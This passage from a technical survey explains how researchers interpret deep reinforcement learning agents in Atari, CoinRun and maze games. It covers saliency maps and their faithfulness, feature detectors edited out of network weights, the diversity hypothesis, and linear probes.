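SARFA can understate the importance of hazards. A hazard often matters because it rules out an alternative action, but SARFA lowers an object's saliency when removing it changes the balance among the alternatives. Suppose an agent in a maze gives "left", "up" and "right" scores of 2, 1 and 0 because a ghost stands on the right, and removing the ghost raises "right" to 3. The share of "left" falls by 0.42, but the balance between the other two actions also shifts, which lowers K to 0.55. SARFA still marks the ghost, but with a saliency of 0.48 instead of the 0.59 it would have if that balance had stayed the same.

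To test SARFA, Puri and colleagues had three strong players mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched the players' choices better than the two older methods did. This test measures agreement with people, but a program may choose the same move for other reasons. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents' maps grew more similar to human visual attention during training, and the same caution applies to that finding.

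### What Greydanus and colleagues concluded

Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to work out the strategies of agents that played six Atari games. They trained the agents with A3C, an algorithm closely related to A2C, and gave the networks a memory of earlier frames.

Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the heat map highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. After the winning shot, it highlighted only the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because this opponent always behaves the same way.

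In Space Invaders, the policy map lit up on one alien, and the value map lit up on the same alien shortly before the agent hit it. The researchers took this as evidence that the agent was aiming rather than spraying shots at dense groups. In Breakout, good agents cut a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce behind it. The value map began to mark the far left of the wall within a single frame and kept marking it for the next 70 frames. The researchers described this as entering a "tunneling mode".

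Greydanus and colleagues also used the maps to diagnose weak agents. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents responded to the corridors they had already cleared but not to the ghosts. The researchers then checked the rewards and found that the agent received no penalty for being caught by a ghost. In Enduro, a racing game, the map highlighted distant mountains instead of the car ahead.

In one experiment, Greydanus and colleagues knew in advance what the heat maps should show. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that revealed the move an expert agent would make, and trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents received random hint pixels and had to use the game itself. Both kinds played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play, but the heat maps clearly distinguished them in all three games tested.

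The hint-pixel test shows that blurring can expose a shortcut that depends on a separate patch of the screen. Natural shortcuts may be harder to find, and one Pong agent's heat map did not show the shortcut the agent followed. Greydanus and colleagues drew their conclusions about luring, aiming and tunnelling from watching the maps alongside the play, without a comparable test.

### How often researchers tested their explanations

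Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers that cited saliency methods and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 papers, that relied on saliency maps. All 46 claims rested on the assumption that the agent focuses on the marked regions. Forty also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour, such as aiming or planning ahead. Only three came with additional experimental evidence.

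For one of the three, researchers suspected that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, had not learned to surface for oxygen. They ran more games and found that it mostly died by suffocation. For the other two, researchers changed the picture. They put an extra pellet next to a path that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training, and the agent left it uneaten. They also inverted the formation of ships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left, which no longer worked. Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the 46 claims and ran no experiment of this kind for any of them.

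Some claims were too vague to test. One paper reported that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not think of an observation that would disprove this claim. They recommend stating, for every claim, what the map marks, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour should result.

### Distorting pixels and changing the game

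Atrey and colleagues also distinguish changes to the picture from changes to the game. Blurring a patch changes pixels but leaves the ball, the bricks and the paddle where they were, and they call this kind of change a *distortion*. It often produces a picture that the game could never display, so we may learn little about ordinary play from the network's response to it.

The alternative is to change the game state and let the game draw the new screen. Shifting the whole brick wall sideways gives a valid Breakout position that still contains the same tunnel. If the agent has learned a rule about tunnels, the rule should still apply. Atrey and colleagues call this kind of change semantics-preserving. The experimenter has to choose the change carefully, because some changes, such as moving the player, can alter the concept being tested as well as its surroundings.

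They made such changes in Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which an experimenter can set every object's position. They trained A2C agents for Breakout and for Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a board of passages while avoiding enemies. For each altered position, they computed gradient maps, blur maps and object maps.

### The Breakout tunnel

Atrey and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the Breakout agent recognizes a partly finished tunnel and aims at it. The heat map marked the tunnel strongly in an ordinary game. The researchers then shifted the bricks sideways, and in other trials mirrored them, with and without the ball and paddle.

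The saliency did not move with the tunnel. It weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when the tunnel moved right, and mirroring the whole scene did not mirror the map. The saliency therefore depended heavily on the tunnel's position, and a tunnel alone was not enough to produce it.

The test measured changes in the map, not where the agent aimed its shots. The agent may have learned a rule for only one tunnel position, or it may aim at all tunnels without this showing on the maps. Either way, the original map was not good evidence for a general rule about tunnels.

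### The Amidar score

The maps for Amidar often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Amidar's enemies move in the same way every game, so the score could tell the agent how far along a memorized route it has got. Atrey and colleagues changed the number on the display in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number at the same intervals
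- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

All four changes affected the rewards the agent collected, usually because it died early, and those that made the score jump around clearly hurt its performance. The saliency of the score stayed close to normal throughout. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was 0.04 to 0.27 for object maps and reached 0.29 for gradient maps, so saliency accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in reward. The paper's text calls all but one of the object-map correlations insignificant, but its appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Even a weak correlation can be statistically significant with a thousand time steps.

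The maps correctly highlighted the score as important, since changing it altered the agent's play. But they showed almost nothing about how the agent used the score, so a researcher with only the maps could not have predicted which changes would harm its play most.

### The Amidar enemies

In 1,000 recorded frames, Atrey and colleagues found only weak correlations between each enemy's saliency and its distance from the player. Nearby enemies had seemed to have higher saliency, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for them and avoid them. In the object maps, none of the five correlations was stronger than 0.3 in either direction, and their signs differed. When the experimenters moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations were even smaller, between −0.06 and 0.04.

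In the blur maps, closer enemies did have somewhat higher saliency during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for all five. Moving the enemies did not reproduce the pattern. Something else that tends to happen when enemies are near, such as the player being in a certain part of the board, may have raised the saliency.

Atrey and colleagues measured distance by adding the horizontal and vertical distances between the player and an enemy, which leaves some room for doubt. On a board of passages, a nearby enemy may have a long way to travel before it reaches the player, so an agent that responds to the length of the enemy's route could show little response to this measure. Still, the pattern that observers thought they saw in the maps was almost absent from the measurements.

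Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might have learned but do not explain its behaviour. They show that plausible readings of the maps can fail when tested, but their evidence comes from only two games and one training method, so it can't establish how often this happens.

### Benchmarks of faithfulness

One response has been to measure how *faithful* a map is, meaning how well the regions it marks match those that affect the network's output. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods on deep Q-networks for four games. Two were blurring and SARFA. The other three came from image recognition: occlusion, which covers one patch at a time with black; RISE, which covers many random areas; and LIME, which hides groups of similar pixels.

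In their first test, Huber and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output backwards. A map that reflects what the network has learned should then change completely. Most methods passed, but the blur maps changed little when the output layer became random, even though that layer determines the action. Huber and colleagues traced this to the blur method's formula, which adds up changes in all the action scores. When they measured only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the output layer. The points display in the invented Pong example revealed the same weakness.

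Their second test, insertion, starts with a completely covered screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those ranked highest on the map. If the map is faithful, the output for the original action should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues covered the screen with either black or random noise. They measured the action's value, which largely reflects how good the position is, separately from its advantage over the other actions.

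With black covering, SARFA had the best advantage score in three of the four games, including Ms. Pac-Man, where it scored 1.70 against 0.06 for a random map. With noise, its Ms. Pac-Man score was −0.74, worse than the random map's −0.22. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat every method on advantage under noise. Changing how SARFA alters the picture raised its Ms. Pac-Man score under noise to 1.12 but lowered its score under black covering to about the random level.

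A map therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to one type of alteration. Blacking out an object and blurring it can give different results, so "the region the agent uses" is less definite than it looks on a heat map. Huber and colleagues found that no method was best throughout. SARFA was better for the choice of action, while occlusion and RISE were better for the value of the position.

### Learned masks

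*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) presents VisionMask, a method that trains a second network to draw the maps while the agent's weights stay fixed. For each possible action, the second network produces a mask that assigns every pixel a value between 0 and 1. A program keeps the pixels the mask selects, fills the rest with background, and gives the resulting image to the agent.

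The network is trained so that the mask for the chosen action leads the agent to choose that action, and the masks for other actions lead the agent away from it. When the agent sees only the pixels outside a mask, it should have no preference between actions. A penalty on mask area prevents the network from keeping the whole screen.

Zuo and colleagues measured accuracy, which is how often the agent chooses the same action from the masked screen as from the full one. They also measured insertion, where higher scores are better, and deletion, which removes the most important pixels first, so lower scores are better. The table gives percentages for two of their six environments.

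| Game and method | Accuracy | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros., blurring | 16.9 | 20.2 | 56.4 |
| Super Mario Bros., SARFA | 16.9 | 21.4 | 55.6 |
| Super Mario Bros., RISE | 80.5 | 38.0 | 18.9 |
| Super Mario Bros., VisionMask | 95.9 | 67.6 | 20.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, blurring | 46.1 | 14.2 | 39.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA | 42.4 | 15.6 | 18.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, RISE | 92.6 | 45.7 | 26.2 |
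| Ms. Pac-Man, VisionMask | 98.7 | 62.8 | 17.0 |

VisionMask leads on most of these measures, but its margin varies. In a driving simulation, its accuracy was 98.1%, only slightly above SARFA's 97.6%. An uninformative map can also score well on accuracy. RISE reaches 80.5% in Super Mario Bros. with maps that mark nearly the whole screen. It scores 2.0% on a measure of how concentrated the marking is, compared with 82.3% for VisionMask.

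The comparison also favours VisionMask because its training rewards almost exactly what the accuracy score measures. The older methods were not designed to produce masks that could replace the full screen. The choice of filling also matters, as VisionMask's insertion score in Super Mario Bros. fell from 67.5% with background filling to 51.7% with black.

Zuo and colleagues add a few examples in which they removed a marked object. In one, the agent moves Mario left near a piranha plant, which the mask marks. When the plant is removed, the agent makes Mario jump right. Removing the plant is closer to what Atrey and colleagues asked for than blurring it, because the game could plausibly display the same scene without a plant. The example shows that the plant affected this move, but not how the agent would respond to a plant elsewhere.

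### From a region to a rule

A more faithful heat map shows more reliably which parts of the screen matter to the agent, but Atrey and colleagues objected mainly to inferring from this that the agent follows a particular rule.

A heat map can mark the same object for two agents that respond to it differently. Suppose one CoinRun agent heads for the coin, while another runs right whenever a coin is anywhere on the screen and otherwise stands still. In ordinary levels the coin is on the right, so both agents run right, and hiding the coin stops both. A perfectly faithful map would mark the coin for both agents, and its accuracy, insertion and deletion scores could be identical. If an experimenter put the coin on the left, the first agent would turn around and the second would run away from the coin. The map would still mark the coin for both, so only their actions would reveal the difference.

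Maps are more useful when researchers test them as predictions. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with ten agents for each of four training methods. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the units that contributed to it, layer by layer, back to the pixels. They then added up each object's saliency over 50 frames.

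In Breakout, about 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks for agents trained with DQN or its variant QR-DQN, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO agents. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Three other saliency methods, including blurring, also marked the bricks heavily.

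This is good evidence that the maps found a real difference in what the agents depend on. But recolouring is what Atrey and colleagues call a distortion, and it doesn't show whether the DQN agents use the bricks to aim, to judge how well the game is going, or for something else.

Beylier and colleagues went further by testing agents' maps in a version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, the second ball earned no reward, but the agents' maps still marked it. The researchers then ran 100 trials in which each agent could reach only one of the balls. Agents mostly went for the ball their maps had marked more strongly, and those trained with the unrewarded ball still played it some of the time. Swapping the balls' colours did not change their preferences. The maps thus predicted which ball an agent would pursue in a new situation, but the result does not show how the agent decides where to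 put the paddle.

All these tests check maps indirectly, because nobody knows the true mechanism of a trained network. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) propose checking explanation methods on a system whose mechanism is fully known. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 in software so that gradient methods can trace a pixel back to the program and memory that produced it. Their two versions match the reference emulator exactly on all 64 supported games. An explanation method that gave wrong answers about the console would be hard to trust on an agent. Correct answers would be weaker evidence, because a trained network may work quite differently from the console.

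## Object and hazard detectors inside a platform-game agent

Heat maps link parts of the screen to the network's output but leave out the layers in between. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a middle layer of a CoinRun agent's network. They worked out which objects its channels respond to, then edited the weights to check their interpretation.

### The agent

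CoinRun's hazards are stationary buzzsaws, enemies that walk left and right, and lava at the bottom of chasms. Levels also contain boxes, which the agent can walk past or stand on. The agent has nine actions: left, right, up, down, two upward diagonals, and three that do nothing.

At each step the agent receives one 64×64-pixel colour image centred on its character. The agent has no memory, so the game draws the character's velocity in the top left corner as two grey squares. The first ranges from black at full speed left to white at full speed right, and the second from black at full speed down to white at full speed up.

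The network has five convolutional layers, the first with 16 channels and the others with 32 each. It then has two layers of 256 and 512 units, and ten outputs that give a score for each action and a value estimate. Hilton and colleagues trained it with PPO for about two billion steps. They used five convolutional layers instead of 12 to make the network easier to interpret, and found that object detection was then concentrated in the third. In a deeper network, object detection was spread over several layers and mixed with features they could not interpret.

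The coin is the only reward, so the value function estimates the probability of completing the level, multiplied by 0.999 for each remaining step. If the agent were certain to reach the coin in 50 steps, the correct value would be 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. The trained agent fails about one level in 200.

### Sorting channels into detectors

The first step is to record the third layer's activity on a few thousand pictures spread across the agent's play. The layer produces 32 numbers at each position in a picture, one per channel. These numbers form a table *X*, with a row for every position in every picture and a column for every channel.

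The second step, non-negative matrix factorization, approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones,

X ≈ WH,

with no negative entries in either. Each row of *H* is a *direction*, a fixed mixture of channels, and each row of *W* gives the amount of each direction at one position. Take an invented layer with three channels, a buzzsaw direction (0.9, 0, 0.1) and a coin direction (0, 1, 0). If the activity at some position is (1.8, 0.5, 0.2), the position contains 2 units of buzzsaw and 0.5 of coin. In the CoinRun agent, most directions turned out to be close to a single channel, so the factorization mainly picked out the channels that mattered.

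Next, the program finds the pictures and positions where each direction responds most strongly and cuts out the surrounding patches. A person looks at the patches and writes a label, such as "coin".

Researchers who study image classifiers often start with random noise and adjust it until the picture activates a unit as strongly as possible. For the CoinRun agent, this produced only clouds of colour, even after Hilton and colleagues retrained it with randomly generated object pictures or added noise. They suspect that the network recognizes objects from small groups of pixels, which is enough for CoinRun's few pictures but gives unpredictable responses to anything else. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar shortcut in a maze game. The colour channel (red, green or blue) that the agents used to detect the goal made them appear to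 prefer goals of a certain shape.

The last step is *attribution*, which divides an output of the network among the activities in the third layer. Let *a* be those activities and *F* the part of the network that turns them into the value estimate. The attribution is

a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The integral is the average slope of *F* as the activities rise together from zero to their actual level, and the program approximates it with ten points along the way. The entries add up to F(a) − F(0), so they account for the whole difference between the actual estimate and the estimate for a silent layer.

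The slope at a channel's actual activity can miss the channel's effect on the value estimate. Suppose the estimate falls by 0.2 as a buzzsaw channel's activity rises from 0 to 1, then stays constant. At an activity of 2 the slope is zero, so a simple gradient would attribute no effect to the buzzsaw. The average slope between 0 and 2 is −0.1, and multiplying it by 2 gives the full effect of −0.2.

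Hilton and colleagues describe positive attributions to the value as good news for the agent and negative ones as bad news. The same calculation works for the score of any action. They also found that factorizing the attributions instead of the activations gave more useful directions, because a channel may respond strongly to something that has no effect on the output. Attributions can be negative, so the program separates their positive and negative parts before factorizing them.

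### The detectors and their labels

Factorizing the activities into 16 directions gave the following labels.

| What the direction responds to | Labels |
|---|---|
| Walls and steps | short left-facing wall; long left-facing wall; step |
| Platforms | left end (two directions); right end (two directions) |
| Boxes | left edge; top left corner |
| Hazards and goal | buzzsaw; coin |
| Screen border | top or right edge |
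| More than one thing | buzzsaw or platform; agent or enemy moving right; velocity squares or left edge of screen; left end of platform or bottom or right of screen |

Both wall detectors respond to left-facing walls, which block an agent running right. None of the detectors is labeled as responding to gaps or lava. The right end of one platform and the left end of the next mark the two sides of a gap, so later layers could compute its position and width from the platform detectors. Hilton and colleagues did not test whether later layers do this.

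A direction can respond to unrelated things in different parts of the screen. The coin direction, for example, also responds to the first velocity square when that square is white, meaning the agent is moving right at full speed. Later layers can tell the two apart by position, because coins never appear in the left half of the screen and the velocity squares are always in the top left corner. Hilton and colleagues found these overlaps by choosing the patch that activated a direction most strongly at each screen position. Choosing patches from the whole screen at once would easily miss them.

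Another weakness of the labels is that the example patches show what activates a direction most strongly, which may differ from what it usually responds to. The patches for the direction labelled "buzzsaw or platform" all contain buzzsaws, yet during play it often responds to platforms without them. If a channel's activity were 10 for a platform with a buzzsaw and 6 for a bare one, its strongest examples would all show buzzsaws, even if bare platforms were 50 times as common and accounted for nearly all its activity.

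Attributions were highly concentrated. In one picture, with the directions reduced to four, ten combinations of position and direction accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution. Coins usually raised the value estimate and enemies lowered it, but some attributions had an unexpected sign. In the same picture, the buzzsaw direction had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right beside it.

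Hilton and colleagues think such signs arise when objects tend to appear together. Coins and long walls, for example, both appear at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the network's value estimate by two percentage points, the network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. Both would give the same estimate in ordinary levels, but the second would make the wall look harmful.

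### A failure and two false detections

Hilton and colleagues traced a few of the agent's rare failures step by step. In one, the agent was in mid-air when a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw from view. The agent has no memory, so it could not account for the hidden buzzsaw and moved too far to the right. By the time the buzzsaw reappeared, the agent could no longer avoid it.

Two other failures had different causes. In one, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, but this made it step off a box onto an enemy. In the other, the platform it was going to land on moved below the edge of the picture. Unlucky random choices of action often contributed to failures.

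To find errors that did not end in failure, Hilton and colleagues searched for steps where an action turned out much better or worse than the value function had predicted. They found two cases in which a detector gave a false positive. In the first, the value rose from 95% to 98% for one step because the coin detector responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. In the second, the value fell from 94% to 85% for one step because the buzzsaw detector responded to the agent's own grey-blue figure, crouching against a mottled background.

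The explanation of the second case is less certain. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, though the agent's figure accounted for more of the fall. Most of the other directions had large positive and negative attributions in the same picture, and part of the total lay outside the named directions. Hilton and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

Neither error changed what the agent did. A detector that matters for the value may matter less for the action. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents with separate networks for policy and value. Compared with a shared network, the policy network's features carried 23% more information about which action the agent had taken between two steps, and the value network's features carried 48% less. Hilton and colleagues' agent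 uses the same layers for both outputs until the last one, so its detectors are available to both. Finding out which detectors affect its moves requires attributing the action scores as well as the value, or changing the network and watching the agent play.

### Editing the weights

Hilton and colleagues tested their labels by removing one direction at a time. If *v* is the direction to remove, the matrix

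P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

deletes the part of any activity that lies along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. With two channels and v = (3, 4), for example, an activity of (6, 8) is exactly twice *v*, so it becomes (0, 0). Hilton and colleagues multiplied the fourth layer's weights by *P*, so that this layer no longer receives the direction. Because each direction was close to a single channel, the edit roughly amounts to disconnecting that channel from the next layer. Researchers working on maze agents have more often changed the activity during play and left the weights alone.

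They made one agent "blind" to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left. Each agent then played 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels each agent failed, by the object it hit. The last row shows the original agent's results in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
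| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made collisions with buzzsaws 34 times as common and hardly affected other failures. If the direction had mainly helped the agent with enemies or general movement, those failures should have increased too. The edit therefore shows that the network *uses* the direction to avoid buzzsaws, which neither the label nor the attribution could establish. Other failures occurred in only 8 to 16 levels in 10,000, so the test could have missed a small side effect.

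Removing the direction for left-moving enemies made collisions with them 29 times as common. Collisions with right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies can turn around, so an enemy that was walking left as the agent approached may have been walking right when they collided.

The edited agent was only partly blind to buzzsaws. When buzzsaws were invisible, the original agent hit a buzzsaw in 32.20% of levels, and the edit produced only about 39% of the increase caused by invisibility. Hilton and colleagues repeated the editing procedure but couldn't raise this share above about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The direction labelled "buzzsaw or platform" may be one of them, though they did not test it separately. They report no test with invisible enemies, so it isn't clear how much of the agent's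 ability to detect left-moving enemies remained after the other edit.

The edits connect a detector to the agent's success or failure but do not explain how the network turns a detected buzzsaw into a jump. That happens in the later layers, where Hilton and colleagues found hard-to-interpret mixtures of objects. A rule such as "jump when a buzzsaw is two steps ahead" may describe the agent's behaviour well, but they did not find it in the weights.

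### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues noticed that the readable layer, the third, detects the objects whose arrangement varies most in the game. CoinRun places walls, platforms and hazards at random in each level. The pictures used to draw these objects vary much less, and the first layers seemed to have memorized combinations of colours. The rules of the game don't vary at all, and the later layers were hard to interpret.

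This led to the *diversity hypothesis*, the claim that readable features tend to form at a given level of description, such as colours and edges, whole objects, or the rules of the game, if and only if training is varied enough at that level.

The "only if" part rests on the idea that a feature usually has to be fairly general for people to understand it. An agent trained on the same few levels can do well by memorizing them, so it doesn't need to learn general features. The "if" part is weaker, because variety can't produce a detector for something that doesn't affect the reward. Hilton and colleagues expect it to hold in most cases but not all.

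They first trained an agent on a fixed set of 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if it had memorized how many steps were left, and its features responded to background objects that play no part in the game. They then trained two agents for each of seven set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers, who were not told the number of levels, independently rated eight features of each agent on whether the feature responded to the same kind of object each time and whether its attribution to the value estimate made sense. The table gives each result as a percentage, for the first agent and then the second.

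| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Readable features, researcher 1 | Readable features, researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8, 64.1 | 52.5, 15.0 | 8.8, 3.8 |
| 300 | 67.0, 67.6 | 22.5, 13.8 | 8.8, 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 74.9, 73.5 | 11.3, 15.0 | 10.0, 21.3 |
| 3,000 | 89.9, 90.4 | 45.0, 23.8 | 26.3, 45.0 |
| 10,000 | 97.5, 97.4 | 90.0, 53.8 | 56.3, 72.5 |
| 30,000 | 98.7, 98.9 | 75.0, 90.0 | 90.0, 83.8 |
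| 100,000 | 99.3, 99.4 | 91.3, 96.3 | 70.0, 77.5 |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so these differences don't show in their training scores. The mean of the four ratings is between 13% and 20% with up to 1,000 training levels. It then rises to 35% at 3,000, 68% at 10,000 and about 84% at both 30,000 and 100,000.

An agent can play new levels well even when researchers can't interpret most of the features they examine. The agents trained on 3,000 levels completed about nine in ten unseen levels, but the researchers could interpret only about a third of their features.

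The ratings are rough, since the two researchers differed by an average of 17 percentage points when rating the same agent. They disagreed most about the first agent trained on 100 levels, where one called 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.8%. The overall rise is much larger than these differences, but small changes, such as the apparent dip between 100 and 300 levels, mean little.

Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that the raters could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because agents trained on few levels have smoother value curves. They also acknowledge that they stopped rating when they thought the trend had become clear, which may have exaggerated it. They call the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

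Rating features partly by their effect on the value may also have lowered the scores of agents trained on few levels. When Garcin and colleagues separated the two networks, the value network's features carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the policy network's carried 20% less. Some of the obscure features in Hilton and colleagues' agents may therefore have mainly helped the agent recognize a level and predict how long it would take. Ratings based on the action scores might have shown a different trend.

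### Evidence from later work

The hypothesis's claim about transfer has more support than its claim about readability. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), agents trained on more levels in several multiplayer games did better on unseen levels but tended to do slightly worse on the training levels.

Garcin and colleagues also prove a limit on how much performance an agent can lose on new levels. If |L| is the number of training levels and *I* is the information that the policy's features carry about which level the agent is in, the average return on the training levels exceeds the average over all possible levels by at most

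√(2D²I / |L|),

where *D* is a constant that depends on the range of possible returns. For the same *I*, four times as many levels would halve this limit. The actual loss may be far smaller.

The agents that Hilton and colleagues trained on 100 levels completed 62% to 64% of unseen levels, which may be only about twice the rate of random play. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured an average score of 3.28 for random moves in a slightly different version of CoinRun. A completed level earns 10 points there, so random play completes about a third of the levels.

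An agent's score also depends on how it chooses actions. Keshari's own agents, trained on 200 levels, scored 5.72 on unseen levels when they sampled actions from their probabilities, but only 3.57 when they always took the most probable action, which was indistinguishable from random play. These agents trained for only 8 million steps, so an agent trained for two billion might not show the same difference.

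Training on more levels helps only if the levels vary in the relevant way. A CoinRun agent trained with the coin always at the end tends to run past a coin placed elsewhere, even if the walls and hazards varied widely during training. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), randomly placing the coin within the last fifth of each training level was enough to make an agent collect it anywhere. This fits the idea that variety matters separately at each level of description, but the experiment measured only the agent's behaviour, not its features.

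There is less evidence on readability. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, describes a CoinRun agent with memory. Most of its individual memory units were hard to interpret, but combinations of them corresponded to buzzsaws, boxes, open chasms, and chasms with an island to land on. The draft reports that the agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often when the box signal replaced the buzzsaw signal, and fell more often when the open-chasm signal replaced the signal for a chasm with an island. These results would extend Hilton and colleagues' findings to gaps and to agents with memory, but the draft leaves out the figures.

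In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) studied whether agents in CoinRun and three other procedurally generated games group similar situations together. They hired 15 people to watch clips from every game except CoinRun, sorted by group, and rate their agreement with three statements about how understandable the groups were. Average agreement was above 4 out of 5 on all three statements for Ninja and Jumper, but on only one for FruitBot.

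The agents had an extra module that sorts situations into groups during training and passes the group number to the policy. Training this module also makes the features group more tightly. A standard plot of an ordinary PPO agent's features in CoinRun showed no clear groups, so the readable groups may come more from the module than from the variety of levels.

Pandey (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained five kinds of agent on only ten CoinRun levels. One kind also earned rewards for reaching situations it could not predict, and its heat maps came to mark platform edges and collectible objects. This result does not necessarily contradict the hypothesis, because a heat map can mark a platform edge even if no channel in the network is a general detector of platform edges. Pandey also did not vary the number of levels.

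A more serious complication comes from Heist, a procedurally generated maze game in which the agent collects blue, green and red keys, in that order, to reach a gem. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, analyses a five-layer network modelled on Hilton and colleagues' design. Training used an unlimited supply of levels because the small network could not learn the game otherwise. If training on varied levels reliably produced one detector per object, this agent should have had separate detectors for the keys and the gem.

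In the first layer, five channels identified the blue key with over 90% accuracy, five did the same for the red key, and three for the gem. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the same channels responded to all four objects, but at different strengths. When the experimenter swapped the object at the end of a corridor and had the agent follow the same path, the channels' activity rose and fell in nearly the same way, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in the two layers. A sparse autoencoder, which is meant to split mixed signals into separate features, also failed to produce one feature per object.

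The Heist results conflict only partly with the CoinRun findings. Hilton and colleagues found their object detectors in the third of five convolutional layers and also could not interpret the later ones, while the strongest evidence of shared channels in Heist comes from the fourth and fifth. The games also differ. A Heist agent has to pursue the same kinds of object in a fixed order, and a shared signal whose strength indicates the current target may suit that task. But the Heist result weakens the simplest version of the hypothesis, that enough variety gives every important object its own channel. None of these later studies trained agents on different numbers of levels and then rated how readable their features were, so the direct evidence on readability still comes from the 14 agents that Hilton and colleagues trained.

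## Experiments that change internal signals in maze and puzzle agents

Hilton and colleagues' weight edits removed a signal from the whole screen at once. Researchers can instead change the network's activity during play, which lets them alter a signal at one place on the board and check whether the agent behaves as if an object had moved.

### Linear probes and their limits

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on the activity of a finished network. For each possible answer *k*, it has a list of weights w_k and computes the score

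l_k = w_kᵀg,

a weighted sum of the numbers in the activity *g*. The probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score. To probe for a wall on the agent's right, researchers record the activity in a few thousand positions, label each one "wall" or "no wall", and adjust the weights until the predictions match the labels. If the probe also succeeds in new positions, the activity contains the information.

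A network may not use a signal even if a probe can read it. Suppose units A and B both have an activity of 1 when there is a wall on the right and 0 otherwise. The later layers multiply A's activity by −3 to get the score for "right", and they don't use B. A probe trained on either unit would detect the wall perfectly. But setting A to zero could make the agent walk into the wall, while setting B to zero would change nothing.

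The probe may also compute part of the answer itself, since the screen already shows every wall. Researchers therefore train a baseline probe on the observation and compare its accuracy with that of the probe trained on the network's activations. If the baseline is much less accurate, the network has computed something that a linear probe could not easily get from the observation, though later layers may not use it.

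Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents in ForageWorld, a survival game with food, water and predators on a 96-by-96 grid. They could use an agent's memory to predict its position accurately at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, which they call a strong indicator of planning. However, decoding can't distinguish planning from following a simple rule. An agent that always returned to the last food patch it visited would also have a predictable position, even if it never compared two routes.

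As with the CoinRun edits, intervening on a signal gives stronger evidence. The experimenter sets the signal to zero, replaces it with activity recorded in another position, or adds a fixed list of numbers to it. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and the experimenter checks whether the action changes as it should if the signal has its supposed meaning.

### The cheese channels

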